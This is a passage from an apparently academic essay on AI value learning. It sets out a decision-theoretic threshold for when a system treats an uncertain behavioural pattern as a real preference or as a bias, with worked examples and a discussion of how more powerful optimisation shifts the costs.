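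Their advice is also hard to follow. They accept that behaviour alone can't reveal what people want, but assume that someone who also knows the planner can work out the reward function, except for preferences that could never affect any action. This is the obvious way to infer values from behaviour, and it requires a model of people's errors. For the same reason, learners with a roughly correct model of people's biases did better in the experiments by Chan and colleagues.

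Gorman and Armstrong would have the system learn values directly, with the help of labelled examples. But the system would learn about both her values and her bias from a label such as "she offered too much because of the ticket". A system that knows her values and watches her choices can also work out many of her mistakes, as the recommender did. Language models have already learned about anchoring from psychology papers. Some kinds of help also require knowing about a person's biases. A system can't usefully tell a student to start her paper earlier unless it knows that she underestimates how long papers take.

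A designer could let one component model people's errors and pass only the inferred reward function to the component that acts. This would mostly delay the danger rather than remove it, because the acting component would still see how people respond. The separation might be enough for a system with limited power and short tasks.

### When to include a doubtful preference

Suppose a system finds a pattern that might be a preference or a bias, and has to decide whether to include it in the reward function. Let p now stand for the probability that the preference is genuine, a for the cost of serving a mere bias, and b for the cost of ignoring a real preference. Including the pattern costs (1 − p)a on average, and leaving it out costs pb. The system should include it when pb is greater than (1 − p)a, which means

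p > a/(a + b).

If the system respects the woman's reluctance to leave her home when it is only loss aversion, she misses a slightly better flat, a harm of 1. If it ignores a real attachment, she loses something she can't replace, a harm of 9. The threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, so the system should respect her reluctance even if it is probably a bias. For a man who spends his savings on lottery tickets, the harms might be reversed, with 9 for acting on his misunderstanding of the odds and 1 for ignoring a real enjoyment of daydreaming. The threshold is then 0.9. If p is 0.5 in both cases, the system should include her reluctance and leave out his desire for tickets.

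The system could also ask. If the answer is reliable, asking is worthwhile whenever its expected loss is lower than that of the better of the other two options. Asking is most valuable when p is exactly at the threshold, where including and leaving out both have an expected loss of ab/(a + b), which is 0.9 in both examples. But the answer may not be reliable, since a man who misjudges the odds may sincerely say that the tickets are a good investment.

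The rule requires a value for p, which has to come from normative assumptions because behaviour alone can't determine it. Someone also has to judge how bad each mistake would be. Still, the rule lets a designer act without settling whether loss aversion is a bias, and a rough guess at p is enough when one mistake would be much worse than the other.

More powerful optimisation usually makes both mistakes more harmful. If both become a hundred times worse, the threshold stays the same, but the most expected harm that a reliable answer can prevent grows from 0.9 to 90. A powerful system should therefore ask far more often, even about patterns that a weak system could safely guess.

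The threshold changes when a and b grow by different factors. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a system that optimises hard drives every omitted attribute to its minimum, so b, the harm from leaving out a real preference, may grow quickly. If a rises from 1 to 10 and b from 9 to 900, the threshold falls from 0.1 to about 0.01, and the system should include almost anything that might be a real preference. But a powerful system can also pursue a bias on a very large scale, which raises a, the harm from including one. If a rises from 1 to 100 and b only from 9 to 90, the threshold rises to 0.53.

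Which harm grows faster probably depends on how the preference enters the reward function. A mistaken preference that enters as a limit, such as "don't move her without her consent", mostly leads to missed opportunities, while one that enters as a target, such as "get him more lottery tickets", gives a powerful system a reason to produce more and more of something nobody wants. This suggests treating doubtful preferences as limits where possible.

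However, many small limits can together rule out almost every plan. If each of 1,000 doubtful limits independently ruled out 1% of the available plans, only about 43 plans in a million would satisfy them all. A system that could consider millions of plans might still find a good one, but a weaker system might find nothing it was allowed to do.
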